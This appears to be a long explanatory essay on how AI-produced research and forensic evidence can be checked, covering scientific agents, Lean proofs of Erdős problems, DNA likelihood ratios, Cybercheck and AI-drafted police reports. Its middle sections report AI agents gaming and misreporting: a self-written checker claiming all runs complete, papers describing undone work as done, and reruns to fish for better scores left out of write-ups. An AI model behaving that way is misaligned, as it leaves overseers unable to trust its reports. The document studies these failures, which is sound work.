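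An expert refuted this. The difference was small, the control group fell between the other two, and nothing in the report indicated that a change of this size would matter to a membrane. A citation to the notebook would lead a reader to the three numbers, which may well be right. But the notebook doesn't contain the premise that the conclusion needs, just as the door log doesn't record whether Rao was carrying the badge.

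Citations can also fail to expose a mistake in the data analysis. Kosmos reported a very strong negative correlation between the same fats and a molecule called carnosine in the warm mice. The expert who reanalyzed the data from scratch found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation, and suspected that Kosmos had mixed up the values for some of the mice. Anyone who reran the cited code would have gotten the strong correlation again.

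The experts never opened the citations, so the test doesn't measure how many were accurate. The citations are still useful for finding out what Kosmos did. But Mitchener and colleagues acknowledge that no automated method can reliably determine whether a claim is accurate, new and important. They suspect that Kosmos did badly on synthesis because it tends to treat statistically significant results as scientifically valuable.

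### Doing the analysis again

An independent reanalysis shows that a result follows from the data and not from an error in one person's code. It can't reveal faults in the data, such as those caused by a broken sensor, and it doesn't test the interpretation of the result.

According to Mitchener and colleagues, an average Kosmos report makes between 75 and 100 claims, and one notebook of analysis takes a scientist about two hours. If a little over half of the claims come from data analysis, as in the sample, redoing all those analyses would take roughly 80 to 110 hours. A reviewer would normally redo only the few that the main conclusion depends on.

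The Kosmos team had its own data-analysis agent test a claim about Alzheimer's disease five times on the same dataset, and all five runs supported the claim. That makes a random error unlikely, but an agent of the same design could make the same wrong choice five times.

An AI system that writes a check on its own work can repeat the original mistake in the check. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 planned to test four families of methods in two settings, but its program scheduled them in only one. The model then wrote a completion checker that took its list of required runs from that program instead of from the plan. The checker therefore reported 41 of 41 runs complete, although four planned runs were missing.

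The same study shows that a reviewer can find many problems by comparing a paper with its own records. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed 15 follow-ups to their published or forthcoming work and set the conditions each had to meet. Nine AI agents each attempted all 15, producing 135 papers. None met all the conditions, and 114 failed an integrity check that compared the paper with the code and logs behind it. In 90 papers the text didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the recorded evidence, and 68 described work as done that the agent had not completed.

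The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was also one of the nine contestants and got the best result, passing the integrity check on 11 of its 15 papers. The rules were strict, since a single failed item failed the whole paper. But judging the papers took only 63 hours, about 3% of the 1,943 hours it took to produce them. The check also needs no evidence from outside the agent's own files, so it makes sense to run it before asking an expert to spend time on a paper.

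Lee and colleagues contrast their benchmark with PaperBench, in which an agent has to replicate a published machine-learning paper from scratch. A new question has no known result to aim for, as a replication does, so the scientists' written conditions had to serve as the target instead.

### Trying the conclusion on new data

A conclusion that goes beyond its data should hold for data that nobody used in forming it. For example, "Rao uses the lab in the evenings" predicts further evening visits, which the investigator can check in next month's door log. "Rao took the laptop" concerns a single event, so it makes no such prediction. The closest test is to work out what else would be true if Rao had taken it, such as the laptop connecting to Rao's home network, and look for evidence of that.

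Kosmos made one claim that the researchers could test in this way. It found that in ageing mice, a family of genes called flippases becomes less active in a group of neurons that Alzheimer's disease attacks early. It proposed that this exposes a signal on the neurons' surface that prompts the brain's immune cells to remove them. The researchers found the same changes, though smaller, in a dataset from another research group. Human data showed a similar decline in the brain region that the disease affects early, but none in a region that it reaches later.

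The second dataset makes it much less likely that the pattern was a quirk of the first. It doesn't establish that immune cells remove the neurons because of the exposed signal, since both datasets record gene activity rather than the removal itself. The test was inexpensive because another group had already collected suitable data. Without such data, testing a conclusion requires a new study.

Data no longer count as new once somebody has used them to improve the result. In 23 of the 135 papers in Lee and colleagues' study, the agent had used data during development that it was supposed to save for the final test. Good performance on those data is weak evidence of good performance on other data.

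### Running an experiment

Some conclusions need evidence that no existing dataset contains. In the study of cold mice, Kosmos concluded that the brain was recycling the building blocks of DNA and RNA to save energy. It argued that the brain wasn't making new ones because levels of the building blocks weren't correlated with levels of their raw ingredients. Mitchener and colleagues point out that the dataset recorded levels at only one moment. The question is how fast each process runs, which can only be settled with measurements over time.

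The experiment behind that dataset shows what an intervention can establish. In two groups of mice, the scientists switched on neurons that make mice cool down. They let one group cool and kept the other at 36°C. A third group served as a control. Only the mice that cooled had smaller brain injuries than the control mice. Since the neurons were active in both treated groups, the protection must have depended on the cold. No amount of data on mice that always cooled when the neurons were active could have shown whether the protection depended on the cold or came from the neurons' activity alone.

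This took surgery, a wait of at least three weeks for the treatment to take effect, and groups of five or six mice for the chemical measurements. An experiment can fail because the groups are too small, or because its result doesn't carry over to other conditions. The trial of Swanson's fish-oil hypothesis found a benefit for only some of the patients. Ideas can also look better before anyone tries them. Lee and colleagues cite research in which AI-generated ideas lost most of their apparent novelty once people had carried them out.

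### Fishing for a better run

Machine learning experiments are cheaper because they run on computers, but this also makes it easy to repeat one until it gives the desired answer. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method that would beat a strong existing one. The researchers compared the results with SDPO, a method people had recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had internet access, and each could use 3,000 hours of graphics processor time.

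On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. The figure drops to 15% after accounting for its method being slower and for the part of the improvement that came from reruns. Even this smaller gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models had repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation produced a better score. In its working notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (a checkpoint is a saved copy of a model in training). In their final write-ups, Fable 5 mentioned its reruns only in passing, and Sol did not mention its own.

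The arithmetic of such reruns is simple. If a useless method has a 5% chance of looking like an improvement in any one run, the chance that at least one of 20 independent runs looks like an improvement is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

A reader who sees only the best run can't know this. The usual safeguard is to fix the number of runs in advance and report all of them, which a reviewer can check by counting the runs in the logs.

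The write-ups also exaggerated how new the methods were, describing the mechanisms in detail but barely acknowledging the earlier work the models had drawn on. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model whose training data probably included the SDPO paper, got the best score by partly reimplementing SDPO, but its write-up did not mention SDPO. Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to check all of such a system's research carefully, which removes much of the benefit of delegating it.

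The study compares the models with a single human invention, so the percentages could be quite different for another one.

### Ten problems that were already solved

Even professionals can confuse whether a result is true with whether it is new. The mathematician Paul Erdős posed thousands of problems, and Thomas Bloom, of the University of Manchester, runs a website that records which of them are still open. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems."

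Bloom objected immediately. As The Decoder reported, "open" on his site means that he personally doesn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found published solutions that Bloom had missed. The OpenAI researchers deleted most of their posts and admitted the mistake. According to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*, the mathematician Mark Sellke had earlier been more careful, writing that the problems were "listed as open."

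Inferring "previously unsolved" from "listed as open" assumes that the list is complete. Checking the mathematics would not have caught the error, which was in the claim about its history. Finding a forgotten solution is still useful, and a reader can check it by opening the paper.

The mistake is easy to repeat. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes how two AI enthusiasts, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, used GPT-5.2 to prove what they thought was a new result on problem 333. A few hours after Barreto announced it, another user pointed out that Erdős had settled the problem in a 1977 paper. In January 2026, a team led by Google DeepMind reported that its search through 700 conjectures from the site had solved four problems and found old solutions to nine others.

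A literature search can never fully confirm a claim of novelty, though a single earlier paper can disprove it. A careful author can say at most that a search of particular sources, on a particular date, found no earlier solution.

### Proofs that a computer can check

The truth of a mathematical result is sometimes much easier to establish. In a proof assistant such as Lean, the author writes the theorem and its proof as code, and a small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the axioms and definitions, so a proved theorem is a rearrangement of them in the strict sense. When Barreto and Price found a solution to another Erdős problem, number 728, Barreto used an AI tool called Aristotle to verify the logic. This time nobody could find an earlier solution.

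Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe how to check a proof from an AI system that may be trying to cheat. A checking program called Comparator holds its own copy of the conjecture. It accepts a submission only if

- the theorem it proves is identical to that copy, including every definition that the conjecture uses,
- it assumes nothing beyond Lean's three standard axioms, and
- the whole proof passes when the kernel checks it again from the beginning, in isolation from the system that wrote it.

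These conditions prevent a model from, for instance, redefining a term to make the conjecture trivially true. The reviewer still has to trust the kernel, Comparator and the isolated environment it runs in, but not the model.

Finding a proof is still hard. Five AI systems attempted 68 conjectures that Bloom had chosen for their interest and difficulty, and each system could spend up to $300 per conjecture. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%), and the others solved none. Counting GPT-6 Astra's failed attempts, the two proofs cost at most about $10,200 each. Some of the failures may have been correct arguments that the model couldn't translate into Lean, especially where Lean's library lacks results that mathematicians take for granted.

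The largest example so far came in November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude. The hypothesis, from 1859, concerns a function that encodes the distribution of the prime numbers. Torres (2026) explains in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge released about 17 million lines of Lean code and no paper, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. The work had taken months, but the Lean community certified the proof the day after the release.

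Eight days before the release, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had said that such a check must cover whether the formal statement matches the ordinary one, whether the code compiles, whether it proves the stated theorem, and whether it exploits a bug in the kernel. Computers can do most of this work, but someone who knows the subject has to compare the formal statement with the original problem.

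That comparison can go wrong. In May 2026 a Google DeepMind team reported that its agent had resolved 9 of 353 formal statements of open Erdős problems, for a few hundred dollars per problem. All nine proofs were valid, but Adamczewski and Bloom found that they covered seven problems, only four of which were unambiguously resolved. In problem 741, "density" has several possible meanings. The agent settled the problem for two of them, and a third remains open.

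A formal check also doesn't explain a proof. With a formally checked proof, mathematicians could be certain that the Riemann hypothesis is true and still need years to extract the ideas behind the proof. Bloom also worries about proofs in ordinary prose, because people increasingly post papers of 100 to 200 pages in which AI found the proof, checked it and wrote it up, and which no human has read. Readers can sometimes find problems in a long prose proof quickly. Readers using AI models reported problems in a 940-page human draft on the Riemann hypothesis within hours. If they had found nothing, that would have been much weaker evidence that the proof was correct than a Lean certificate.

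Most conclusions outside mathematics can't be proved this way. Lean could confirm that certain premises imply that Rao took the laptop, but the dispute would be about whether those premises are true.

### Asking people who know the question

Expert reviewers can judge things that no program tests, including whether the question was worth asking and whether the evidence is strong enough for the conclusion. For some mathematics, expert review is also the only practical check. When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that a model had disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs among a given number of points in a plane can be the same distance apart, nine leading mathematicians wrote a companion paper on the proof and its importance.

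Adamczewski and Bloom describe a more routine review in the First Proof project, which asked AI systems to prove ten results that mathematicians had already proved but never published. Thirty referees reviewed 39 submissions, with two or three assigned to each. They could consider originality, clarity and citations as well as correctness, and could ask for revisions. But their judgements were subjective, and the organizers will need referees again for every new system.

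In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers on AI, with six days and $3,000 in model usage for each. The papers' original authors, who were best placed to judge the results, then graded them on the six-point scale that AI conferences use. One of the agents' papers got 2, a "reject," and the other got 1, a "strong reject."

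The agents did all the engineering. They debugged their computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and supplied a script to reproduce every result, but their conclusions were weaker. One question was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is given data unlike its training data. The agent tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none helped, and concluded that no such signal would. Viet Nguyen, who co-wrote the original paper, called this "a huge leap." Rerunning the script would have confirmed every number the agent reported, but it would not have tested that conclusion.

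Kirgis and colleagues found no sign that the agents had hidden or misrepresented experiments. The agents gave up their more marketable claims when the evidence went against them. This seems to conflict with Epoch AI's findings, perhaps because the tasks differed. Epoch's models had a score to beat, which gave them something to inflate, while Kirgis's agents had an open question and could report a negative result. Both studies are too small to estimate how often either behaviour occurs.

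The reviewers in the Kirgis study knew that AI had written the papers, and had already answered the same questions in their own way. Either could have made them harsher. Kapoor and Narayanan, in *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* (2026), acknowledge that the team's leaders are known for taking a side in the debate about self-improving AI. To guard against bias, they recruited collaborators with other views and released the reviews and logs, except logs that would reveal an unpublished paper. Repeating one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol produced almost all the same failures.

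This kind of review takes experts days, so the study covers only two papers. Ordinary peer review is quicker but less reliable. In 2014 and 2021 the AI conference NeurIPS had two committees assess the same submissions, and the committees disagreed on whether to accept roughly a quarter of them. Because NeurIPS rejects most papers, this means a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted ones. Reviewers also aren't expected to verify every line, so acceptance is weak evidence that a particular claim is true.

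AI reviewers would be far cheaper, and in this study they identified many of the same problems as the experts. The agent's own reviewer objected that six failed statistics don't establish that nothing works. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats, without changing their approach. Over fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never recommended acceptance. That matches the human verdicts, but both papers were poor, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have had the same record. Testing whether it can recognize good research would require giving it good papers too.

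## Forensic analysis, from extracted records to opinions about events

Forensic examiners often have to reach a conclusion about a single past event, which nobody can repeat like an experiment. Much of their work is copying and calculation that a second examiner can redo exactly. But a court usually wants to know what a person did, and to answer that, the examiner has to add premises that aren't in the records.

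### From a drive to a person

Suppose the missing laptop turns up in a storeroom, and an examiner looks for signs of who used it that night. Four steps come before any opinion about Rao:

1. The examiner copies the whole drive through a write blocker, a device that prevents the examiner's computer from changing the original.
2. A program calculates a hash of the drive and a hash of the copy. If the two match, the copy is exact.
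3. A parser, which translates raw data into readable records, finds a sign-in by the account "rao" with the time 1772572320. This number counts the seconds since the start of 1970 in UTC, the world's reference time, and it comes to 21:12 on 3 March 2026.
4. Another program adds the sign-in to a timeline with the door log. The door log uses local time, an hour ahead of UTC, so the sign-in belongs at 22:12, which is 32 minutes after badge 114 left the lab.

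A second examiner with the same drive should get the same result at each step, so mistakes are easy to correct once somebody looks for them. They can still matter a great deal. If the program treated 21:12 as local time, the sign-in would appear to fall within the 38 minutes when Rao's badge was in the lab.

The matching hashes don't show that the laptop's clock was right, or that nobody altered the drive before the examiner received it. The examiner could test the clock against an outside record, such as a mail server's log of the same session.

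"The account 'rao' signed in at 22:12" is a rearrangement if the background premises include an accurate clock. Changing it to "Rao signed in at 22:12" removes little more than the word "account," but it turns a checkable operation into an opinion. The changed sentence is a new inference, because a colleague might have known the password, or the laptop might have signed in automatically when somebody opened the lid.

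Sometimes the software goes from a record to a conclusion about an event before the examiner does. If a parser puts a time in a column headed "last opened by user," a reader will assume that a person opened the file, even though a backup program may have done it.

### Where a language model fits

A seized phone or server can hold far more records than an examiner has time to read. *Digital Forensics in the Age of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that language models suit this work because the volume and variety of digital evidence can overwhelm traditional methods. *Scout* (2025), which describes a system for finding evidence with language models, is more cautious. It cites an early study of ChatGPT by Scanlon and colleagues, who suggested using the model to analyse logs and write scripts, but only if people closely supervised it and proofread all its output.

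Having a model write a short script to convert timestamps is probably safer than having it convert them itself, because the examiner can read the script, test it on records with known answers and then run it on the whole log. If the model converts 40,000 timestamps itself, a correct answer in one row gives little assurance about the next.

Testing a model on timelines also requires a suitable score. Studiawan, Breitinger and Scanlon (2025) propose a standard method for such tests and recommend BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how many words a text shares with a reference answer. Simple versions of these measures can miss the errors that matter most in a timeline. Suppose the reference answer is "Account rao signed in at 22:12 local time," and the score is the share of its eight words that appear in the model's answer.

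| Model's answer | Words shared | Score |
|---|---|---|
| "Account rao signed in at 21:12 local time" | 7 of 8 | 0.88 |
| "At 22:12 somebody logged on as Rao" | 3 of 8 | 0.38 |

The answer with the wrong time gets more than twice the score of the correct one. A more useful test would compare each event's time, account and source row with the records, and count missing and invented events separately. It would also count the sentences that name a person when the record contains only an account, because a model could make that mistake throughout even if it got every time right.

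### Source, activity and offence

Forensic scientists have their own way of describing how far a conclusion goes beyond the evidence. Cook, Evett and colleagues (1998), in *A Hierarchy of Propositions*, distinguish three levels. If the examiner found a fingerprint on the laptop's lid, the propositions could be:

- **Source level:** Rao left the fingerprint.
- **Activity level:** Rao carried the laptop out of the lab.
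- **Offence level:** Rao stole the laptop.

Each level requires more information than the one before. To infer from the fingerprint that Rao carried the laptop, the examiner has to know how often Rao handled it at work, since daily use would leave prints on the lid anyway. Theft also depends on whether Rao had permission and meant to keep the laptop, questions that examiners normally leave to the court.

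Even a proposition at the source level, the lowest in the hierarchy, is usually a new inference rather than a rearrangement of the evidence. An examiner can measure the ridges in a print and list where they agree with Rao's, but the conclusion "Rao left the fingerprint" also depends on how likely another person's print would be to agree equally closely.

ISO 21043, the international standard for forensic science, similarly separates what examiners observe from the opinions they form. Its parts on interpretation and reporting date from 2025. When evaluating evidence, an examiner has to consider how probable the observations are under competing propositions, such as how probable the fingerprint would be if Rao took the laptop and if somebody else did. The report has to let readers see which statements are opinions and what those opinions are based on.

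### Likelihood ratios

The usual way to express the result of that comparison is a likelihood ratio,

LR = *P*(*E* | *H*₁) / *P*(*E* | *H*₂)

which is the probability of the evidence *E* if one hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the other is true. *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* (2024) describes this framework as widely recommended. A ratio above 1 supports *H*₁, a ratio below 1 supports *H*₂, and a ratio of exactly 1 supports neither.

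The Royal Statistical Society's *Communicating and Interpreting Statistical Evidence* uses the prosecution of Barry George to discuss activity-level propositions, and the case shows why both probabilities matter. Police suspected George of murdering the television presenter Jill Dando, and scientists found a single particle of gunshot residue in his coat pocket. A later review put the chance of finding such a particle at about 1 in 100 if George had fired the gun and about the same if he had not, so the ratio was 0.01 / 0.01 = 1. A jury had already convicted him, but the Court of Appeal quashed the conviction in 2007, and a second jury acquitted him. The mistake was in how people interpreted the particle, so nobody needed to show that the laboratory had misidentified it.

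A likelihood ratio is not the probability that a hypothesis is true. *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (2025) gives the rule for combining it with everything else a judge or jury knows:

odds after the evidence = likelihood ratio × odds before the evidence

Suppose the suspect and 10,000 other people are equally likely to have left a trace, so the odds that the suspect left it start at 1 to 10,000. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 raises them to 1 to 10, or a probability of about 9%. Someone who reads the ratio as "1,000 to 1 that the suspect left it" commits the prosecutor's fallacy.

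Ratios can also come from tests of examiners. If examiners declare a match for 90 of 100 pairs of prints from the same finger and for 2 of 100 pairs from different fingers, a declared match has a ratio of 0.90 / 0.02 = 45. *Evidential strength of categorical expert witness statements* points out that such a figure applies to experts and pairs of samples comparable to those in the test. The ratio for a smudged partial print could be much lower.

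### One DNA sample, two ratios

DNA examiners increasingly rely on software for these calculations. A standard DNA profile covers about 20 markers, which are stretches of DNA where a short sequence repeats. The number of repeats varies from person to person, and everyone has two copies of each marker, one from each parent. An instrument displays the variants in a sample as peaks on a chart. If several people touched an object, their peaks overlap, and if they left very little DNA, some variants may not produce a visible peak.

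Probabilistic genotyping programs estimate how probable the observed peaks are with and without the suspect as a contributor, then divide the first probability by the second. Suppose one marker shows a peak only for variant 12, and the suspect has variants 12 and 14. If he contributed, his variant 14 must have failed to show. A program that gives this failure a probability of 0.2 will produce twice the ratio of one that gives it 0.1, from the same peak.

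The program multiplies the ratios from the separate markers, so small differences can grow very large. If two programs differed by a factor of 1.72 at each of 20 markers, always in the same direction, their final ratios would differ by a factor of about 51,000 (1.72²⁰).

*Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (Thompson, 2023) describes a real gap of this size. A man in California was charged with drug possession, and two leading programs analysed the DNA on a drug package. Both supported the hypothesis that he had not contributed to it. STRmix gave a ratio of 24 in favour of that hypothesis. TrueAllele gave between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used to estimate how common each variant is, so its figure was at least 50,000 times higher. Thompson compared the results marker by marker and traced the difference to the programs' modelling methods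 and settings, their estimates of how much DNA each person left, and the height at which they started to count a peak.

Developers of both programs replied that the two had not received the same input. Kalafut, Curran and colleagues (2023), who include a scientist at the institute that makes STRmix, argue in *Comments arising from WJ Thompson "Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping"* that more similar inputs would have given more similar results. Cybergenetics, which develops TrueAllele, explains in *TrueAllele® Featured On Dateline Episode in Bucket Hat Case* that STRmix ignores peaks below a set height, while TrueAllele can use all of them.

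These replies account for much of the gap but don't establish which ratio to believe. Whether to discard low peaks is a judgement, since a low peak may be a trace of somebody's DNA or just noise from the instrument. A perfect record of the data would trace both programs' results to the same chart and show which peaks each one used, and rerunning each program would give roughly the same answer as before. Neither check would settle the dispute, which is about premises in the software that the chart doesn't contain.

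*Likelihood Ratio as Weight of Forensic Evidence* (2017) argues more generally that, because of such choices, a likelihood ratio is always partly personal, and that an expert who reports one should also explore the range of values that reasonable models could produce. For the drug package, that range would run at least from 24 to 16.7 million. The court could still see from it that both programs' results pointed away from the defendant, which may have been all it needed to know.

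Validation studies can help because the people running them know the answer. A laboratory mixes DNA from known people, runs the program and looks at the ratios for those who did and didn't contribute. A simple rule indicates whether the ratios are too strong. Let *R* be the ratio in favour of "did not contribute." If the program's probabilities are right, the average of *R* over true contributors is at most 1, because

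Σ *P*(*E* | contributed) × *P*(*E* | did not contribute) / *P*(*E* | contributed) ≤ 1

The probabilities under "contributed" cancel, and those under "did not contribute" cannot add up to more than 1, so a true contributor can get a ratio of *k* or more against having contributed at most 1/*k* of the time. For a ratio of 24, the limit is about 4% of true contributors, which a laboratory could check with a few hundred samples. For a ratio of 1.2 million, the limit is fewer than one in a million, and no laboratory will prepare enough mixtures to check that directly. STRmix's weaker claim is therefore much easier to test, though that doesn't make it the better estimate.

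The test mixtures also have to resemble the evidence. On 36 mixtures of DNA from two to five people, the two programs gave broadly comparable ratios, although some individual results differed. That is reassuring about ordinary samples, but how the programs treat low peaks matters most in samples with very little DNA, like the one on the drug package.

### Cybercheck and its missing records

Thompson and the developers could at least argue about the same chart, but critics of Cybercheck, a system that the Canadian company Global Intelligence sold to American police, had almost nothing to examine. A promotional article on Police1 described the system as gathering data from many layers of the internet and correlating identities, interactions and locations. Cybercheck cost as little as $309 a case, according to Wired's *This AI Tool Helped Convict People of Murder* (2024). The company's founder,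 Adam Mosher, testified that it was entirely automated and used only public information.

Cybercheck's reports placed people at crime scenes using a "cyber profile," a collection of names, email addresses, phone numbers and other identifiers. A report might list a contact between a suspect's profile and a wireless device near the scene. To conclude that the suspect was there, a reader has to accept that the identifiers belonged to the suspect, that one of the suspect's devices made the contact at the reported time, and that the suspect was carrying that device.

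In August 2022, Cybercheck produced a report on Phillip Mendoza, a suspect in a fatal shooting in Akron, Ohio, on 2 August 2020. It placed his profile at the address of the shooting with 93.13% accuracy, but on 20 August, apparently because a police employee had entered the wrong date. Cybercheck later produced a second report with the right date but the same devices, time of day and accuracy. The company stood by both reports, telling Wired that a profile can appear at the same place on different dates. Prosecutors dropped the evidence two days before a hearing on its reliability. Mendoza later pleaded guilty, but his plea doesn't show that the program had located him.

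Wired and NBC News, whose 2024 investigation is in the AI Incident Database, found several other results that people had tried to confirm:

| What Cybercheck reported | What others found |
|---|---|
| Mendoza's profile near the shooting | Warrants to Sprint and Google produced nothing that placed his devices there |
| A Texas suspect's profile in contact with a printer near the place where police found a body | Nobody could locate the printer by the time of the hearing |
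| Social media accounts of two robbery suspects in Akron | Defence experts could not find the accounts |
| An email address of a suspect in Ohio | The email provider said the address had never existed |
| A suspect's profile in contact with a router at a house in Colorado | A resident of more than 20 years had never had a router by that name |
| An abducted girl and her mother in Oregon | Wired counts this among the cases where Cybercheck appears to have been accurate |

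These failures can't be used to estimate an error rate, because reporters and defence lawyers tend to hear about the cases that went wrong. Other users were more satisfied. Police in Aurora, Colorado, called the system beneficial in two of five cases, and a prosecutor in Akron's county said that in the cases that went to trial, detectives had also found some of the same things. But even a correct lead, like the one in the Oregon report, can be of little use without its evidence. The officer in charge couldn't obtain a search warrant with it, because Cybercheck had supplied nothing to support the location.

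Mosher defended the reports as if they only rearranged existing evidence, testifying that a skilled investigator would "come up with the exact same results" from public information. Asking an investigator to reproduce the results would be a good test, but Cybercheck didn't keep the data needed to run it. By Mosher's account, the full data would be too large to store, so Cybercheck kept only what it selected as relevant and discarded the rest, including any evidence that an email address belonged to someone else. The accuracy figures depended partly on this discarded evidence, so nobody could recalculate them.

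Public information may also never have been enough. Rob Lee, of the cybersecurity training company SANS Institute, reviewed some reports for Wired with a team of researchers. He explained that finding out when a device contacted a wireless network requires intercepting the signal or having the logs of the device or network, none of which are public. Global Intelligence replied that analysts working with the police were manually replicating its results, but did not address Lee's point.

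Outside testing didn't fill the gap. According to NBC News, Mosher testified in one case that nobody had peer-reviewed the software, and in a later one that the University of Saskatchewan had. A university spokesman denied that the university had done so. Judges in New York and Ohio excluded Cybercheck evidence, though an Ohio appeals court later faulted an exclusion for reasons unrelated to whether the technology worked.

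A record of sources would have let the defence see which email address or router each of Cybercheck's conclusions depended on, though it would not have made those conclusions true. Several of the failures in the table came to light as soon as somebody looked for such a source.

### Police reports drafted from audio

Police reports pose a different problem, because the recording usually exists but may not contain what the report needs. *Generative Suspicion and the Risks of AI-Assisted Police Reports* (Ferguson, 2025) explains that a report is often the only official account of an incident and can influence decisions from pretrial detention to plea bargains. Draft One, made by the body-camera company Axon, writes a first version of the report. A program transcribes the camera's audio, a variant of ChatGPT turns the transcript into a narrative with bracketed gaps, and the officer fills them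 in, edits the text and signs it.

Departments are still deciding whether to use such tools. *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports* (Mcwhinney, 2026) reports that San Diego's police prohibited AI-written reports earlier in 2026, but in July asked companies for information about programs that could help write them. The contract would be worth an estimated $500,000 to $3 million.

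According to Police Magazine, Axon says that Draft One works strictly from the transcript and that the company adjusted the model to prevent speculation. The bracketed gaps can also help prevent it. A sample draft in Axon's *Comparing quality between Officer-only and Draft One report narratives* has a gap for the officer to justify giving a driver a warning instead of a citation. The officer may never have said the reason aloud, so leaving a gap is better than guessing.

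But the same sample ends with the officer and driver "departing the scene without further incident." The transcript can support the claim that nobody mentioned a further incident, but Draft One doesn't process the video, so it can't rule out one that made no sound. The officer was there and can confirm the sentence, but might not notice that it needs confirming if they read quickly.

Audio can also mislead by adding events that never happened. Techdirt's *Axon Insists Its AI Makes Police Reports Easier* (2026) recalls a Utah case in which an AI-written report described an officer turning into a frog, apparently because a film was playing in the background. That error was obvious, but if the film had been a crime drama, the report could have included a character's threat with nothing to mark it as fiction.

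Adams and colleagues tested whether supervisors catch such problems. They gave 92 experienced police supervisors 80 reports from an earlier randomized trial, 20 of them written with Draft One, without saying which. The supervisors could tell them apart no better than chance and approved about 22% of the reports in each group. They rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy, by enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th, but found no difference in overall quality.

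The accuracy result is only suggestive. Its *p*-value is 0.038, and the study tested six aspects of quality. With six independent tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be about 26% (1 − 0.95⁶). The AI-assisted reports scored worse on all six aspects, but the same supervisors rated every aspect, so the six results aren't independent evidence. The ratings also measure how accurate a report seemed to a supervisor, which may differ from how well it matched the recording.

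More worryingly, supervisors approved the AI-assisted reports just as often as other reports, even though they rated them less complete. The lower ratings make sense because the drafts omit anything the officer saw but didn't mention. But since supervisors approved the reports anyway, their signatures are weak evidence that somebody has added the missing observations.

Axon and some of its customers have a better opinion of the product. The US Justice Department's COPS Office quotes the police chief of Boulder, Colorado, who had seen no problems since introducing Draft One in January 2024 and extended it from minor incidents to all cases after prosecutors praised the reports. Axon's chief executive has said that Draft One could free up a quarter of an officer's time. But the independent randomized trial in *No Man's Hand* (2024) found that officers using it wrote their reports no faster.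 Anchorage's police also found no time savings, according to the EFF, a civil liberties group, partly because officers had to add what the camera's microphone had missed. Checking a draft thoroughly may take as much time as automated drafting saves.

Someone reviewing a finished report would want to know which sentences the model wrote and which the officer added or changed. In July 2025 the EFF concluded that there was no meaningful way to audit the use of Draft One, which did not keep its original drafts at the time. The reviewer could still compare the report with the recording. But if the recording didn't support a sentence, the reviewer couldn't tell whether the officer had added something they saw, or the model had invented it and the officer hadn't noticed.

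## Legal and professional rules that separate organizing from interpreting

When a police report or an AI-made timeline reaches a court, somebody has to decide whether it only organizes the evidence or interprets it. Intelligence agencies, medical regulators and the European Union make similar distinctions for their own reasons, and they don't all draw the line in the same place.

### Summaries, aids and opinions in American courts

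Suppose the case of the missing laptop goes to trial in a US federal court, and the door log has 40,000 entries, too many for jurors to read. *Rule 1006. Summaries to Prove Content* allows the court to admit a summary, chart or calculation to prove what voluminous records contain. The records themselves must be admissible, but nobody has to introduce them. The party offering the summary must let the other parties examine or copy the originals, and the judge can order that party to bring them to court. A table of every visit by badge 114, with the minutes added up, should qualify, but the conclusion "Rao took the laptop" should not, because the log doesn't record that.

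Rule 107 of the *Federal Rules of Evidence* (House Committee on the Judiciary, 2025), which took effect in December 2024, allows illustrative aids that help jurors understand the evidence or a party's argument. The aid's usefulness must not be substantially outweighed by dangers such as misleading the jury. The aid is not evidence, and jurors normally can't have it while they deliberate. A prosecutor could therefore show a timeline with "Rao leaves with the laptop" at 21:40 to illustrate the argument, but would need evidence to prove that Rao took it.

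Rule 702 covers expert opinion. The expert must be qualified, and the party calling the expert must show that, more likely than not,

- the expert's specialized knowledge will help the jury,
- the testimony has a basis in sufficient facts or data,
- it is the product of reliable principles and methods, and
- the opinion reliably applies them to the facts of the case.

Judges often consider whether anyone has tested an expert's method, how often it produces errors, and whether other specialists have reviewed and accepted it. These questions come from the Supreme Court's 1993 *Daubert* decision.

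AI makes even the organizing of evidence harder to check. The agenda book of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts changes to these rules, describes a drug-trafficking case in which the government offered spreadsheets that were supposed to contain only what the suspects had written on an encrypted messaging service. The defendant disputed this, arguing that European officers had used several programs, probably including AI, to decrypt and organize the messages, and that someone had modified the files repeatedly. The government couldn't explain the process, so the judge refused to admit the spreadsheets without further proof of their accuracy.

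Using AI for arithmetic can also cause trouble. In a 2024 New York case, a financial expert had used Microsoft Copilot to check a damages calculation but couldn't remember the prompt. When the court entered one prompt into Copilot repeatedly, it got a different figure each time. With an ordinary spreadsheet, the other side could have repeated the calculation exactly.

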